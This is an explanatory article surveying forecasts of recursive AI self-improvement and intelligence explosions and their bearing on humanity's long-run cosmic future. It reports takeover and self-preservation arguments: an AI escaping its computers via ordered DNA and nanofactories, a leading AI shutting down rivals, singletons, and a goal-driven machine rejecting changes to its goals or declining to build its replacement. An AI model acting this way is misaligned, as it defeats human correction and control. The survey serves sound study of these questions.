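# Self-improving AI and predictions about the long-run future of the universe

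## What is being predicted, and from what

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. Some forecasters believe this process will go so fast and so far that the resulting systems will determine the future of the Earth, the galaxy and much of what lies beyond. Others expect fast but limited improvement, or no explosive improvement at all. The dispute began about sixty years ago with a short argument by a statistician.

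In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine far better than the cleverest human being at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, the machine would design better machines than people can, those machines would design still better ones, and human intelligence would be left far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was obedient enough to explain how people could control it. He opened the paper by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

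For decades, people discussed the argument mostly outside universities. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) noted in *The Singularity* that Good's article was largely unappreciated in its day, and that much of the discussion since had taken place on internet forums and in popular books. But by 2026, *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) reports, a start-up called Recursive had based its business on the idea and several others were working on it. In September of that year, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) urged governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their co-authors included researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies.

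### The six steps

Good's reasoning concerns machines and the machines they design. A forecast about the cosmos needs a good deal more. The whole chain has six steps, listed here with the later section that tests each one:

1. AI systems do AI research (*What has been measured so far, and how earlier forecasts have fared*).
2. Each gain in AI speeds up the next (*Does AI research repay itself fast enough?*).
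3. The process ends far above human ability (*How time, computing power and data limit the loop*).
4. That ability turns into physical power (*From better software to factories, energy and spaceflight*).
5. Whoever holds the power spreads beyond the solar system (the same section, and *What the absence of visible aliens implies*).
6. The aims of whoever spreads persist (*Does the speed of the start matter to the distant future?*).

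Steps 1 to 3 are about how AI improves, and steps 4 to 6 are about what the AI, or the people who control it, then do with matter and space. Evidence for one half is not evidence for the other, and a person can accept any step without accepting the next.

Step 1 has the most evidence. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI systems wrote over 80 per cent of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. But step 2 does not follow from step 1. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that AI doing a growing share of the work does not by itself demonstrate a sustained loop, and that a change to one component need not make the whole system better at research.

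Step 2 requires something close to what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He thought this the most crucial assumption in Good's argument. It could fail if more intelligent systems are not always better designers, or if the gains shrink with each generation. In his example, a 10 per cent gain in intelligence yields only 5 per cent at the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine is better than its maker, yet the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. Good (1962) also suggested that a selfish machine might not want to design the much better machine that would replace it.

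Step 3 can fail even if step 2 holds, since a loop may speed up for a while and then hit a ceiling. Chalmers accepted that the ceiling might be close to human intelligence, though he found that hard to believe. He worried more about what he called defeaters: a disaster, a loss of interest, or a deliberate decision to stop.

Even people who take an explosion seriously have doubts about step 4. Chan and colleagues concede that generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, because experiments take time, specialised materials need supply chains, and regulation slows things down. Chalmers argues more generally that the capacity that improves itself may not be the one people care about. If programming ability explodes, the ability to do science or to take over the world rises with it only to the extent that these abilities are correlated, and it isn't obvious whether they are.

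A craft starting from Earth's position needs to travel at about 0.2 per cent of the speed of light to escape the Milky Way, as Ord explains in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021). A craft bound for another group of galaxies also has to keep working for millions of years. Step 5 also requires a motive, which does not follow from having the power to carry it out.

Step 6 is perhaps the least examined. The physicist Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculated that if a civilisation expands between galaxies at more than about 26 per cent of the speed of light, signals from most of the space it finally fills can never reach home. The founders could not find out whether their distant colonies still shared their aims, so those aims would have to survive in the colonies without the founders' help. Ord suggests that values might drift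 so far over such spans that we would hesitate to call the result the same civilisation.

Someone who gives each of the six steps an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about 26 per cent. The final outcome could be more likely than that, because it doesn't depend on every step. A civilisation of ordinary human researchers might reach the stars over many thousands of years without an intelligence explosion, in which case steps 5 and 6 would come true and step 2 would be false.

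### Recursive self-improvement, intelligence explosion, takeoff

People use "recursive self-improvement" in a wide sense and a narrow one, and some apparent disagreements come from this difference in usage. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the wide sense in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). It ranges from cases where humans still do almost all the research to cases where AI does all of it. It includes a system that edits its own files, a system that builds an entirely new system, and loops whose gains soon dwindle. AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and data centres can together form the loop, so it doesn't require a single machine that improves itself.

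In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) distinguish weak from strong self-improvement. A weakly self-improving system gets better at its tasks within a fixed framework, while a strongly self-improving system also gets better at improving. They find no deployed system that has convincingly done the latter. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about present AI and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun. The wide sense, which includes the weak form, is safer to start from because it leaves open the size of the effect, which is the point in dispute.

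An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement strong enough that AI capability rises far faster than human researchers could raise it. Chan and colleagues describe it as advances that would otherwise take years arriving within months or less. They focus on the software explosion, in which better algorithms alone drive the process while the stock of computer chips stays roughly fixed. Companies can use better software in further research almost immediately, but they have to wait for manufacturing and construction before they can use better chips.

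Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which machines think faster without thinking any better. Faster chips speed up the machines that design chips, so the next chips arrive sooner. Either explosion could happen without the other, but together they would reinforce each other.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years to decades. A slow takeoff may reach the same level of ability as a fast one, so an argument about its length does not settle step 3.

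### Three shapes of growth

Much of the disagreement over steps 2 and 3 is about the shape of the growth curve. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, like money at fixed interest. In super-exponential growth, the percentage rate keeps rising. Singular growth is super-exponential growth that would mathematically reach infinity at a finite date. The table shows each kind of growth over five periods, starting from 1.

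| Periods elapsed | Exponential (doubles every period) | Super-exponential but not singular (×2, then ×3, ×4, ×5, ×6) | Singular (5 ÷ (5 − periods elapsed)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 8 | 24 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 120 | 5 |
| 5 | 32 | 720 | no finite value |

The singular column grows the slowest of the three until almost the end, rising by 25 per cent in the first period, then by 33, 50 and 100 per cent. It differs from the other two because its doublings crowd together so quickly that infinitely many fit into five periods. The first doubling takes two and a half periods, and each one after that takes half as long as the one before. The middle column eventually overtakes every exponential, but its value is finite on every date.

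Ord retells a singular model that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff built in 1985. In the model, computers double in speed after two years of research, and AI researchers running on those computers then take over the work. Each doubling in speed halves the time to the next, so the doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on. After four years, both the speed of the machines and the amount of research they can do are infinite.

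Modellers usually write this feedback as dA/dt = kAᵖ, where A is some measure of AI capability, dA/dt is its rate of increase, k is a constant and p expresses how strongly capability feeds back on its own growth. Growth is exponential if p is 1 and singular if p is above 1, as in the last column of the table, where p = 2 and k = 1/5. The formula cannot produce the growth in the middle column, and Ord objects that modellers have therefore treated two very different kinds of growth as one. A slightly different equation, dA/dt = A log A, gives growth that is faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite. Ord also argues that real loops move in discrete steps, from one AI system to its successor, and that growth can then be singular only if the time per step shrinks towards zero fast enough.

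The definition of A also matters. In several recent models, A is efficiency, meaning how much research labour a given stock of chips can supply. Ord points out that those models show an explosion of labour, and that nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion of intelligence itself.

He doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity, and Chalmers notes that finite energy alone would prevent it. The singular curve is meant to describe the early part of a process that must eventually level off. But if the limit is many orders of magnitude above the starting point, the curve could still describe most of the growth, even if it fits for only a short time.

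### The reachable universe and the cosmic endowment

The claims about reach depend on the fact that most of the visible universe is already out of range. Gravity holds the Milky Way and its nearest neighbours together. Beyond that group, the space between galaxies is stretching, so they move apart like marks on a rubber band, and the stretching is speeding up. The more distant a galaxy, the faster it recedes, and past a certain distance, called the event horizon, nothing that leaves today can ever arrive, not even light. Ord puts the event horizon at 16.5 billion light years (a light year is the distance light travels in a year). About 20 billion galaxies lie within it, less than 5 per cent of those now observable. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field, a long-exposure photograph of very remote space, have already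 crossed it. Their old light still arrives, but no one from Earth will ever visit them. The reachable universe is the part inside the event horizon that a probe leaving now could ever get to. A probe at half the speed of light gets half as far as light does, so it can reach only an eighth of the volume. The cosmic endowment is the matter and energy in the reachable universe that a civilisation starting from Earth could in principle use. All these distances assume that the expansion keeps accelerating, as it does in the standard model of cosmology, and Ord cautions that this is not settled science.

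### Three views

The first view, which needs all six steps, is that self-improvement will run away and its outcome will decide what happens to the cosmic endowment. The second is that AI research will speed up dramatically and then be limited by time, hardware and the physical world. The third is that self-improvement will not run away, because research gets harder faster than AI gets better at it, or depends too much on things AI cannot speed up.

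## The case that an intelligence explosion will decide the future of the universe

### Forecasts of a universe of computers

The roboticist Moravec (1992), in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, expected intelligent machines to take over space because human bodies are badly suited to it. Organisations of robots would spread outward and rebuild whatever they occupied. As their territory grew, the undeveloped frontier would become a smaller share of it, so competitors would gain more from making better use of the matter they already held than from claiming new matter. They would do this by packing more computation into each atom. Eventually everything in the inhabited part of the universe would be computing something or storing useful data.

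He also estimated how many simulated cities would fit. The solar system contains about 10⁵⁶ atoms, and he allowed 100 atoms per bit. A simulated person with their immediate surroundings needs about 10¹⁸ bits, so a city of a million needs 10²⁴, and the solar system could hold 10³⁰ such cities. For the whole visible universe he gave 10⁵¹, although his figures of 10¹¹ stars per galaxy and 10¹¹ galaxies imply 10⁵². Counting only the roughly 20 billion galaxies that can still be reached gives about 2 × 10⁵¹.

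Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, predicted that robots would reach human-level reasoning between 2030 and 2040. He wrote that machines would eventually continue working until "coarse physical nature has been converted to fine-grained purposeful thought". Moravec (1999), in *Robot*, called such machines "children of our minds" and thought we should want them to outdistance us.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a similar forecast in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He divides the history of the universe into six epochs. The first five are physics and chemistry, life, brains, technology, and the merger of human and machine intelligence. In the sixth, intelligence spreads from Earth and turns matter and energy into computers, until the universe "wakes up". Kurzweil thought this could happen by about the end of the twenty-second century, but only if there is some way around the speed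 of light. Otherwise, the spread would take billions of years and be limited to the reachable universe.

Moravec's forecast relies on competition among many machines, which would shape the outcome more than anyone's values. Kurzweil's relies on the continued exponential growth of technology. Neither requires a single winner or a sudden explosion. The stronger claim comes mainly from later writers, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argue that the first AI to improve itself past a certain point will determine what happens to everything within its reach.

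### The premises

Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's arguments differ in detail, but both depend on roughly the steps set out earlier and on the further premise that the leader can stay ahead of every rival. Chalmers defends the first two premises in the table and is more cautious about the rest.

| Premise | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| Machines will match people at AI research and then surpass them. | Empirical |
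| Each gain in ability leads to further gains, large and quick enough to carry the process far above human level. | Empirical |
| A system far above human level can soon acquire great physical power. | Empirical |
| The first such system, or whoever controls it, can keep every rival from catching up. | Empirical, and partly a matter of policy |
| Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more matter and energy, so the winner will expand into space. | Partly conceptual, but whether real AI systems pursue goals in this way is empirical |
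| The winner will protect its goals from change. | Partly conceptual and partly empirical, for the same reason |

If all six are true, the goals of the first such system, or of its controllers, determine how the cosmic endowment is used.

### Matching and surpassing human researchers

Chalmers gives two reasons to expect human-level AI. The brain is a physical machine, so engineers should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Some philosophers object that a simulated brain might behave intelligently without understanding anything. Chalmers answers that his argument depends only on the behaviour, because a machine with superintelligent output will transform the world whether or not it understands what it is doing.

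The argument that AI will surpass human ability also assumes that engineers will reach human level by a method they can easily improve. Ordinary reproduction doesn't qualify, because it creates human-level intelligence but parents can't refine it to produce geniuses. Brain simulation doesn't either, because making a simulation more accurate only brings it closer to the original brain. Chalmers thinks machine learning does qualify, because developers can improve the learning algorithm and extend the training. Companies use machine learning to build today's leading AI systems.

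Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, thinks human intelligence is very unlikely to be close to the maximum. Most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and they write computer programs with brains that evolved largely for outwitting other people. A machine could run a billion steps in sequence without error, copy itself, move onto more hardware and rewrite its own code.

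This case doesn't depend on human-level AI arriving soon. In 2010, Chalmers thought it was more likely than not by 2100, but he would have been surprised to see it before 2040.

### Returns on reinvested thinking

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Yudkowsky frames it as a question about returns, meaning how much more ability a mind gains when it applies its existing ability to improving itself.

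He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A chain reaction grows if k, the average number of neutrons that each neutron goes on to produce, is above 1, and dies out if k is below 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because it depended on the 0.6 per cent of neutrons that emerge after a delay. If the reactor had reached the same k with only the neutrons that emerge at once, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a chain reaction therefore depends on how long each round takes as well as on the return from each round.

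Self-improvement could likewise go three ways. With k below 1, it fizzles out. With k slightly above 1, AI speeds up economic growth, but gradually enough that people have some chance to react. With k well above 1 and short rounds, an intelligence explosion follows. Yudkowsky expects short rounds because an AI could rewrite its own software or rent more computers. He uses the reactor only to show which quantities matter, not to claim that minds behave like uranium.

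#### The evidence from human evolution

His main evidence for high returns is the step from ape-like ancestors to humans. It took about five million years, and brain size grew only about fourfold. Natural selection worked in much the same way throughout, and later improvements don't seem to have taken ten times as long as earlier ones. Large gains in ability therefore did not require exponentially more hardware or selection.

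Yudkowsky also argues that better brain design must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile. The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. If extra thinking had been of little use, any mutation that made the brain more efficient would have allowed it to shrink and save energy, but it became larger instead.

Selection pushed on hominid brains from outside, at a fairly steady rate. A self-improving AI would supply the push itself, and the push would strengthen as the AI improved. A simple calculation shows how much this changes. Suppose that ability A is proportional to Xⁿ, where X is all the design effort spent so far. If effort arrives at a constant rate and n is 1, ability grows in a straight line. Now let the effort spent each year be proportional to ability itself. Growth then follows the earlier formula dA/dt = kAᵖ (whose k is just a constant, unlike the reactor's),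 with p equal to 2 − 1/n:

| Curve of ability against total effort | p | Growth once ability supplies the effort |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns (n = ½) | 0 | Straight line |
| Constant returns (n = 1) | 1 | Exponential |
| Increasing returns (n = 2) | 1.5 | Singular |

Yudkowsky interprets the evolutionary record as evidence of constant or moderately increasing returns, which correspond to the second and third rows. He also expects a threshold below which an AI is too weak to improve itself significantly and will stall without outside help. A somewhat stronger AI will start improving itself at an accelerating rate, and few systems would stay between these two states for long.

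The comparison with chimpanzees has a weakness. People landed on the Moon and chimpanzees did not, but no human could have done it alone. Speech and writing let millions of people build up knowledge over centuries, and a species acquires that ability only once. If that ability explains most of the gap between humans and chimpanzees, there may be no similar gap between humans and a better-designed mind.

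Yudkowsky accepts that our ancestors crossed such thresholds, but he doubts that they crossed all of them or got far past the ones they crossed. People pass on skills slowly and imperfectly, whereas machines might transfer a complete skill from one to another. But he concedes that one can hardly tell from growth records alone whether past gains were one-offs.

The evolutionary evidence counts against the view that every small gain in intelligence requires exponentially more resources, but it is much weaker evidence about machines above human level. Yudkowsky grants that the difficulty of increasing intelligence almost certainly follows a different curve for engineers than it did for evolution. He also notes that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, so the pressure towards larger brains seems to have eased fairly recently.

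#### Chalmers on shrinking gains

Chalmers argues that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is relatively small, yet Turing helped to design the computer and an average person would have designed nothing of importance. A 10 per cent gain in ability might therefore produce a next generation that is more than 10 per cent better. This comparison is weak evidence for a general law, especially as Turing could build on the work of many other mathematicians.

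The argument doesn't need a general law, however, because the gains only have to continue long enough to reach superintelligence. If superintelligence means 100 times human ability on some reasonable scale, and each generation is 10 per cent better than its maker, 49 generations are enough. Chalmers gives a similar answer to the worry that an AI that is good at designing AI may lack other abilities. Even if it is a poor scientist, it may be able to build a good one.

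In 2012 Chalmers replied to 26 commentaries on his paper and was mildly disappointed that none of them concentrated on whether gains would stay proportional. Others have since addressed this question, including the philosopher Thorstad, who argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) that both Chalmers and Bostrom rely on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth.

#### Bostrom's formula

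In *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, Bostrom expressed the same problem as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the effort each unit of improvement takes. Suppose a human team supplies 100 units of effort a year, the AI adds one unit for every point of its own ability, and each further point takes 10 units of effort.

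| AI's ability | Total effort per year | Effort needed per point | Points gained per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 120 | 10 | 12 |
| 100 | 200 | 10 | 20 |
| 900 | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| 900, if research has become ten times harder | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |

At an ability of 100, the AI contributes as much as the people do. Bostrom calls this point the crossover, because after it the AI's own work drives most of its improvement. But the last row shows that passing the crossover does not guarantee an explosion. If improvements become harder to find as fast as effort grows, progress is no faster than before.

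Bostrom gave reasons to think recalcitrance would be low around human level. A machine that had just learned to read well could absorb whole libraries, and if enough computers already existed, its owners could quickly run it on many more. Developers have since used up part of both advantages by training their systems on enormous collections of text in very large data centres. We can only find out how fast recalcitrance rises by measuring it.

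### From intelligence to physical power

Yudkowsky describes one way a superintelligent program could get out of its computers. It works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make molecules to order, and uses the resulting proteins to assemble microscopic factories. Those factories then make faster processors and whatever else the AI needs.

Yudkowsky accepts that in some fields, faster thinking would not speed up experiments. Astronomers who thought twice as fast would still be limited by their share of telescope time. But he argues that most laboratories close at night, which suggests that their scientists' working hours limit them more than their equipment does. If equipment did become the constraint, a sensible AI would work on improving it. He admits that building instruments takes longer than rewriting code, so the physical world could slow the whole process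 down, as delayed neutrons did in Fermi's reactor.

Yudkowsky wrote that if an AI could solve protein structure prediction by thought alone, molecular nanotechnology would probably follow very soon. In 2020 AlphaFold, a specialised program built by the company DeepMind, largely solved structure prediction for single proteins, and no such technology followed. This suggests that protein folding was a smaller part of the difficulty than Yudkowsky's scenario implied. It doesn't refute the claim about superintelligence, because AlphaFold can't plan a factory.

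The physicist Max Tegmark takes this premise furthest in *Life 3.0* (2017). He argues that an intelligence explosion could quickly bring technology to a plateau where only the laws of physics limit it. The speed of light and the expansion of space would then determine how far a civilisation could spread. Tegmark does not claim that such an explosion is certain.

### One winner or many

An intelligence explosion spread evenly across thousands of competing systems would transform the world without putting any one system in charge. The conclusion about a single set of goals therefore depends on the fourth premise, that the leader pulls away from its rivals. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* sets out the usual reasoning for this premise. An AI that improves itself also improves its ability to improve itself, so its advantage compounds. Rivals might not notice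 at first, because the process may need few outside resources.

Bostrom calls the result a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world completely. He thought whoever had such a lead could use it to form a singleton, a single authority with no rival at the highest level. If the lead lasted, that authority would have the cosmic endowment at its disposal.

In Yudkowsky's example of how a small lead might grow, the leading project is seven days ahead when its AI starts to improve explosively. A week's lead normally matters little, but if the AI reaches superintelligence within that week, it can shut down the second project.

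The economist Robin Hanson disputed this picture in a series of blog posts in 2008, which Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. He pointed to Douglas Engelbart, whose small team pioneered the computer mouse and other tools in the 1960s to help it build better tools, but never came close to taking over anything. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's self-improvement loop was too weak. He argued that the result depends on how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of improvement, and he thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world when Engelbart's team had not.

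Their disagreement depends largely on whether AI improvements spread beyond the project that makes them. Yudkowsky observes that rich countries do not keep pulling further ahead of poorer ones, because knowledge crosses borders and imitation is easy. Humans did pull away from chimpanzees, because no human gene could spread into the chimpanzee population. There will be many winners if AI improvements spread as ideas do, but only one if they stay where they arise, as genes do. He expected a single winner because AI designs were too different to share parts, leading projects might keep their work secret, and very high returns would overwhelm most other factors.

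Yudkowsky moved somewhat towards Hanson's view on this point, partly because chess programs had improved faster once programmers began to publish their code. Since then, leading AI companies have begun to keep much of their research secret, which helps a leader stay ahead. But they have also come to build systems of broadly similar design, so a method that works for one is likely to work for the others.

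### What the winner would want

The last two premises concern goals. Yudkowsky argues that intelligence and goals are independent, so a highly intelligent machine could want almost anything. Very different goals still require the same first steps. Someone who wants to fill space with happy people needs matter and energy, as does someone who wants to fill it with giant cheesecakes, and both would do better if they were more intelligent. Almost any large-scale goal therefore leads to expansion into space, even if nobody builds an AI that desires conquest for its own sake.

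By the same reasoning, a machine will try to keep its goals. A machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible will judge any proposed change to itself by how many paperclips would result. Changing that goal would lead to fewer paperclips, so the machine will reject the change.

An AI might also have modest goals, or be built not to improve itself at full speed. Yudkowsky thinks such a design should be possible, though hard. Chalmers lists factors that could prevent an explosion, and considers a lack of motivation, in people or in the machines, the most likely. Believers in an explosion can answer that one AI strongly motivated to create greater ones would be enough. Chalmers accepts this if that AI comes first, but thinks other advanced systems may be able to stop it if it comes later.

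The argument from goals is strong for an imagined agent that pursues one fixed aim with perfect consistency, but it does not settle whether engineers will build anything like that. Nor does it imply that the outcome must be bad. Yudkowsky holds that whether a powerful AI is good or bad depends on the goals its makers give it, and that high returns raise the stakes for both good and bad outcomes. If a single AI wins, its goals decide everything, but if a million cooperating AIs share the universe equally and only one cares about people, one millionth of the universe goes to purposes that people value. He points out that this would still be a great deal of matter.

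## The case for a fast but limited acceleration

A second group of writers accepts that automated research would speed up progress enormously. Unlike Yudkowsky and Bostrom, they expect years of upheaval before AI reaches superintelligence, and they expect the acceleration to run into limits.

### What "slow takeoff" means

The AI safety researcher Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, measured takeoff by the growth of the world economy. In his slow takeoff, world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year takes 100 per cent. The world economy now grows at about 3 per cent a year, which doubles it in a little over two decades. In a slow takeoff, the economy would still grow faster than it ever has. Christiano called it slow only in contrast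 with a takeoff in which life looks fairly normal until one system suddenly pulls ahead of everyone.

Christiano's main reason is that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will have built a slightly less intelligent one, which will already have transformed the economy and given its owners almost as much military power as the better one would. The most advanced system would then have rivals that are nearly as capable, so it would be harder for a single project to take control of everything.

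Yudkowsky's evidence from human evolution also looks weaker on this view. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so their failure to develop much of it is weak evidence of what a brain like theirs could do with that selection. AI companies try to make their systems useful at every stage, so Christiano expects no jump like the one from chimpanzees to humans. He accepts that this answer works less well for differences among people. The mathematician John von Neumann, for example, was far better than most people at technical work, though his brain was of roughly ordinary size.

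Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. His definition also doesn't specify how much warning people would get, because an AI or a small group could gain irreversible control before the growth figures changed. The researcher Tom Davidson later modelled a similarly gradual takeoff. According to *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, he predicted about three years between AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year.

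### How quickly research effort could grow

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), of the research organisation Forethought, estimated how much technological progress automated research would bring. They measure AI research effort as the number of human researchers, working remotely, who would contribute as much. The computing power companies have for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the number of models of a given ability that each unit of computing power can run grows about tenfold. Together these trends multiply the number of AI workers by about 25 a year, while human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year.

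The tenfold figure is based partly on the falling price of running models. In less than three years, the price of running a model with a given score on a general-knowledge test fell from $20 to about $0.04 per million tokens (the fragments of text that models process). This drop may overstate how quickly research gets cheaper, because developers can tune a small model to do well on a test without making it a good researcher.

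Even very rapid growth in AI's contribution to research has little effect while that contribution is small. That changes at parity, when AI systems together can do about as much research as all human researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse think parity is likely within two decades. If companies started with AI systems equivalent to 100,000 expert researchers, and that workforce grew 25-fold a year, it would match the world's ten million or so human researchers in about 17 months.

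They then consider two scenarios for the decade after parity. In the cautious one, companies can no longer make training runs larger, and no software explosion occurs. In the aggressive one, they can still scale up a lot, and AI accelerates its own improvement.

| Over the decade after parity | Cautious | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used to train each leading model | No growth | 1,000-fold |
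| Efficiency of algorithms | 10,000-fold | 10 million-fold |
| Computing power for running models | 1,000-fold | 10,000-fold |
| Total AI research effort | About 10 million-fold | About 100 trillion-fold |

The paper later gives the lower total as ten-billion-fold, which contradicts its table, but the argument doesn't depend on the larger number.

### A century of progress in a decade

More research effort does not bring proportionately more progress. Researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work, and the easiest discoveries come first. Economists often describe both effects with an equation of this form:

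rate of progress = k × Rᵃ ÷ Tᵇ

R is research effort, T is the level of technology already reached, and k is a constant. Duplication makes a less than 1, and the growing difficulty of discovery makes b greater than 0. Using a model of this kind, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress at recent rates would take ten years if research effort grew about 600-fold in that time, or roughly one doubling a year. Their cautious scenario would produce more than three centuries of progress in the same ten years.

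The calculation treats research as pure thought, but Chan and colleagues concede that experiments and equipment also limit progress. If research can't do without these, each increase in thinking will help less than the one before.

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that this would slow progress, but offer three replies. Mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation could advance far enough to raise the average even if medicine stood still. Where equipment is scarce, AI could do the equivalent of millions of years of human work to choose the best experiments and analyse the results. AI systems doing research would also have advantages over people, such as expertise in many fields at once. To allow for the remaining delays, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required growth in research effort from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade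 is more likely than not.

That extra factor of ten is a guess, and the conclusion is sensitive to it. If research effort went through only half as many doublings as in the cautious scenario, it would grow about 3,000-fold, which is enough to meet the original 600-fold requirement but not the stricter one.

Average progress across all fields may also be the wrong measure for predicting the far future. A decade could bring a century's worth of progress overall, with most of it in mathematics and software and much less in rocketry and power generation. Spreading into space depends on fields like rocketry and power generation, where physical testing matters most.

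### Three loops

How long an acceleration can last depends on what AI is improving. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops, in which AI can write better AI software, design better computer chips, or run the factories that make chips and chip-making equipment. Each loop gives AI more capacity for the next round of work, and the software loop is the fastest. The figures in the last column come from MacAskill and Moorhouse.

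| Loop | What delays each round | How far it could go |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Training and testing a new system, which takes weeks to months | Today's language models need roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain uses by adulthood, and the brain is probably not the limit |
| Chip design | Manufacturing and installing the new chips, which takes months to years | Physics limits how little energy a calculation can use |
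| Chip production | Building factories and power plants, which takes years at first | All the sunlight reaching Earth would supply about 10,000 times the energy people now use, and solar farms in space could capture over a billion times more |

The loops could run one after another. If software approached its limits within a year or two, better chip designs could keep progress going, and making more chips could keep it going for much longer. The later loops require machines that can do physical work, so their speed depends on how fast industry can grow.

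The order also affects who gains power. A software explosion could happen inside one company that already owns enough chips. Chip production depends on specialised suppliers in many countries, and a company that needed all of them would find it harder to leave everyone else behind. A slower explosion that includes the physical economy would therefore probably spread power more widely.

### Simulating a software explosion

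In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated the size of the first loop. Their simulation starts when AI can replace each human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The company's computing power, including what is available for experiments, stays fixed from then on.

Three uncertain quantities determine the result:

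- **The initial speed-up.** Their central estimate is that software progress becomes eight times faster when full automation begins, within a range of 2 to 32.
- **The returns to research, r.** This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. They use a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a central estimate of 1.2.
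- **The distance to the limits of software.** As software gets closer to those limits, r falls and progress slows.

They ran the model many times, each time drawing the three quantities at random from their ranges. They estimated about a 60 per cent chance that AI makes more than three years of progress in under a year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it makes more than ten. A "year of progress" means the total improvement in AI during a recent year, from both better software and more computing power.

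These numbers come from a rough calculation. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has supplied about half of recent AI progress. If software then improves eight times as fast and computing power stays fixed, total progress is four times as fast. One year at that pace brings four years of progress, even if r is exactly 1 and the loop never speeds up. To fit ten years of progress into one, software must improve 20 times as fast on average, which usually requires both a large initial speed-up and strong returns.

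OpenAI released GPT-2, which wrote fluent but nonsensical text, about four years before GPT-4, which could answer sophisticated questions about science and law. The more likely outcome is therefore a leap of very roughly that size within a year, starting from systems that already match the best human researchers. That would be an extraordinary change, but it might leave AI far short of the technological plateau that Tegmark describes.

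These probabilities are the judgement of two researchers. Nobody has observed a fully automated AI laboratory, so the model's inputs depend heavily on extrapolation and guesswork. The results also do not independently confirm the century-in-a-decade estimate, because Davidson works at Forethought with MacAskill and Moorhouse.

### Whether the limits would hold

People who expect a runaway explosion think these limits are too low or too uncertain to rely on. To estimate how far software could improve, Davidson and Houlden asked various people how much more efficient than the brain it could become, then had reviewers check the answers. Critics responded that nobody knows this limit well enough to justify the range the two used, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. One of the two accepted this as a fair criticism in the discussion of *How quick and big would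 a software intelligence explosion be*. The 20 per cent figure is therefore better read as a cautious estimate than as a ceiling.

*Foom and Doom 1* raises a more basic problem for anyone who expects a smooth takeoff. Progress can be gradual only if some obstacle that is slow to remove holds it back. That obstacle must let AI become impressive but still keep it from superintelligence, even after researchers have spent hundreds of person-years on experiments. The essay argues that no obvious obstacle fits this description.

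Davidson and Houlden's model suggests that the computing power needed to test new ideas could limit the acceleration. A company can copy its AI researchers thousands of times, but the copies all share the same chips. This limit is strong under current methods, since training a leading model takes enormous computing power, but it would be weak if someone discovered a way of building AI that needs far less, because the chips that companies already own would then be more than enough.

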